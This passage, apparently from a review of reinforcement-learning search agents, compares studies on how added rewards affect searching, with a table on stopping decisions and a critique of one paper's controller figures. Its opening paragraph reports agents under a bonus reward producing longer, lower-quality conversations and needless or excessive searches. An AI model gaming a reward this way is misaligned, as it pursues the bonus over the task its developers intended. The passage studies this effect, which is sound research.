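Wan and colleagues came closest to measuring off-task behaviour, since they recorded longer conversations and lower quality under an added reward. Liang and colleagues also observed it when full penalties made their agent stop searching. Dupty and colleagues measured repetition, but it was worst in the agent with no added reward. Singh and colleagues tracked redundant calls during training but did not test whether their reward also caused needless new ones. Zhai and colleagues measured only how the bonus affected the number of questions solved, and Nong and colleagues guarded against excessive searching but did not measure how much of it the bonus caused.

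Xiong and colleagues tested whether their trained agent stopped searching at the right time by forcing it to search once more after it had decided to answer, or by removing its last search.

| Questions | Searches on average | Agent's own choice | One more search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.6 | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 2.4 | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

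Adding one search lowered accuracy slightly, and removing one lowered it greatly. The agent therefore seems to stop at about the right point on average. The large drop is unsurprising because the agent runs so few searches that removing one often leaves it with none.

It is less clear how much the controller contributed. Xiong and colleagues report average accuracy of 41.1% with it and 30.3% without it. But the seven scores behind the second figure average 28.9%, and each is identical to a score they list for one of two versions of an earlier agent. In a separate analysis of 200 wrong answers, removing the guidance on when to continue mainly led to more cases in which the agent searched too little.

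Agents also fail to use information they have already found. Zhai and colleagues looked at the five questions that only the agent trained without the bonus solved. The original model had typically retrieved a paragraph containing the name it needed for its second search, but it then rephrased its first question, wrote a query that was too specific or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent's first search was nearly identical, but it copied the right name into its second. A bonus for finding that paragraph would have rewarded both agents equally.
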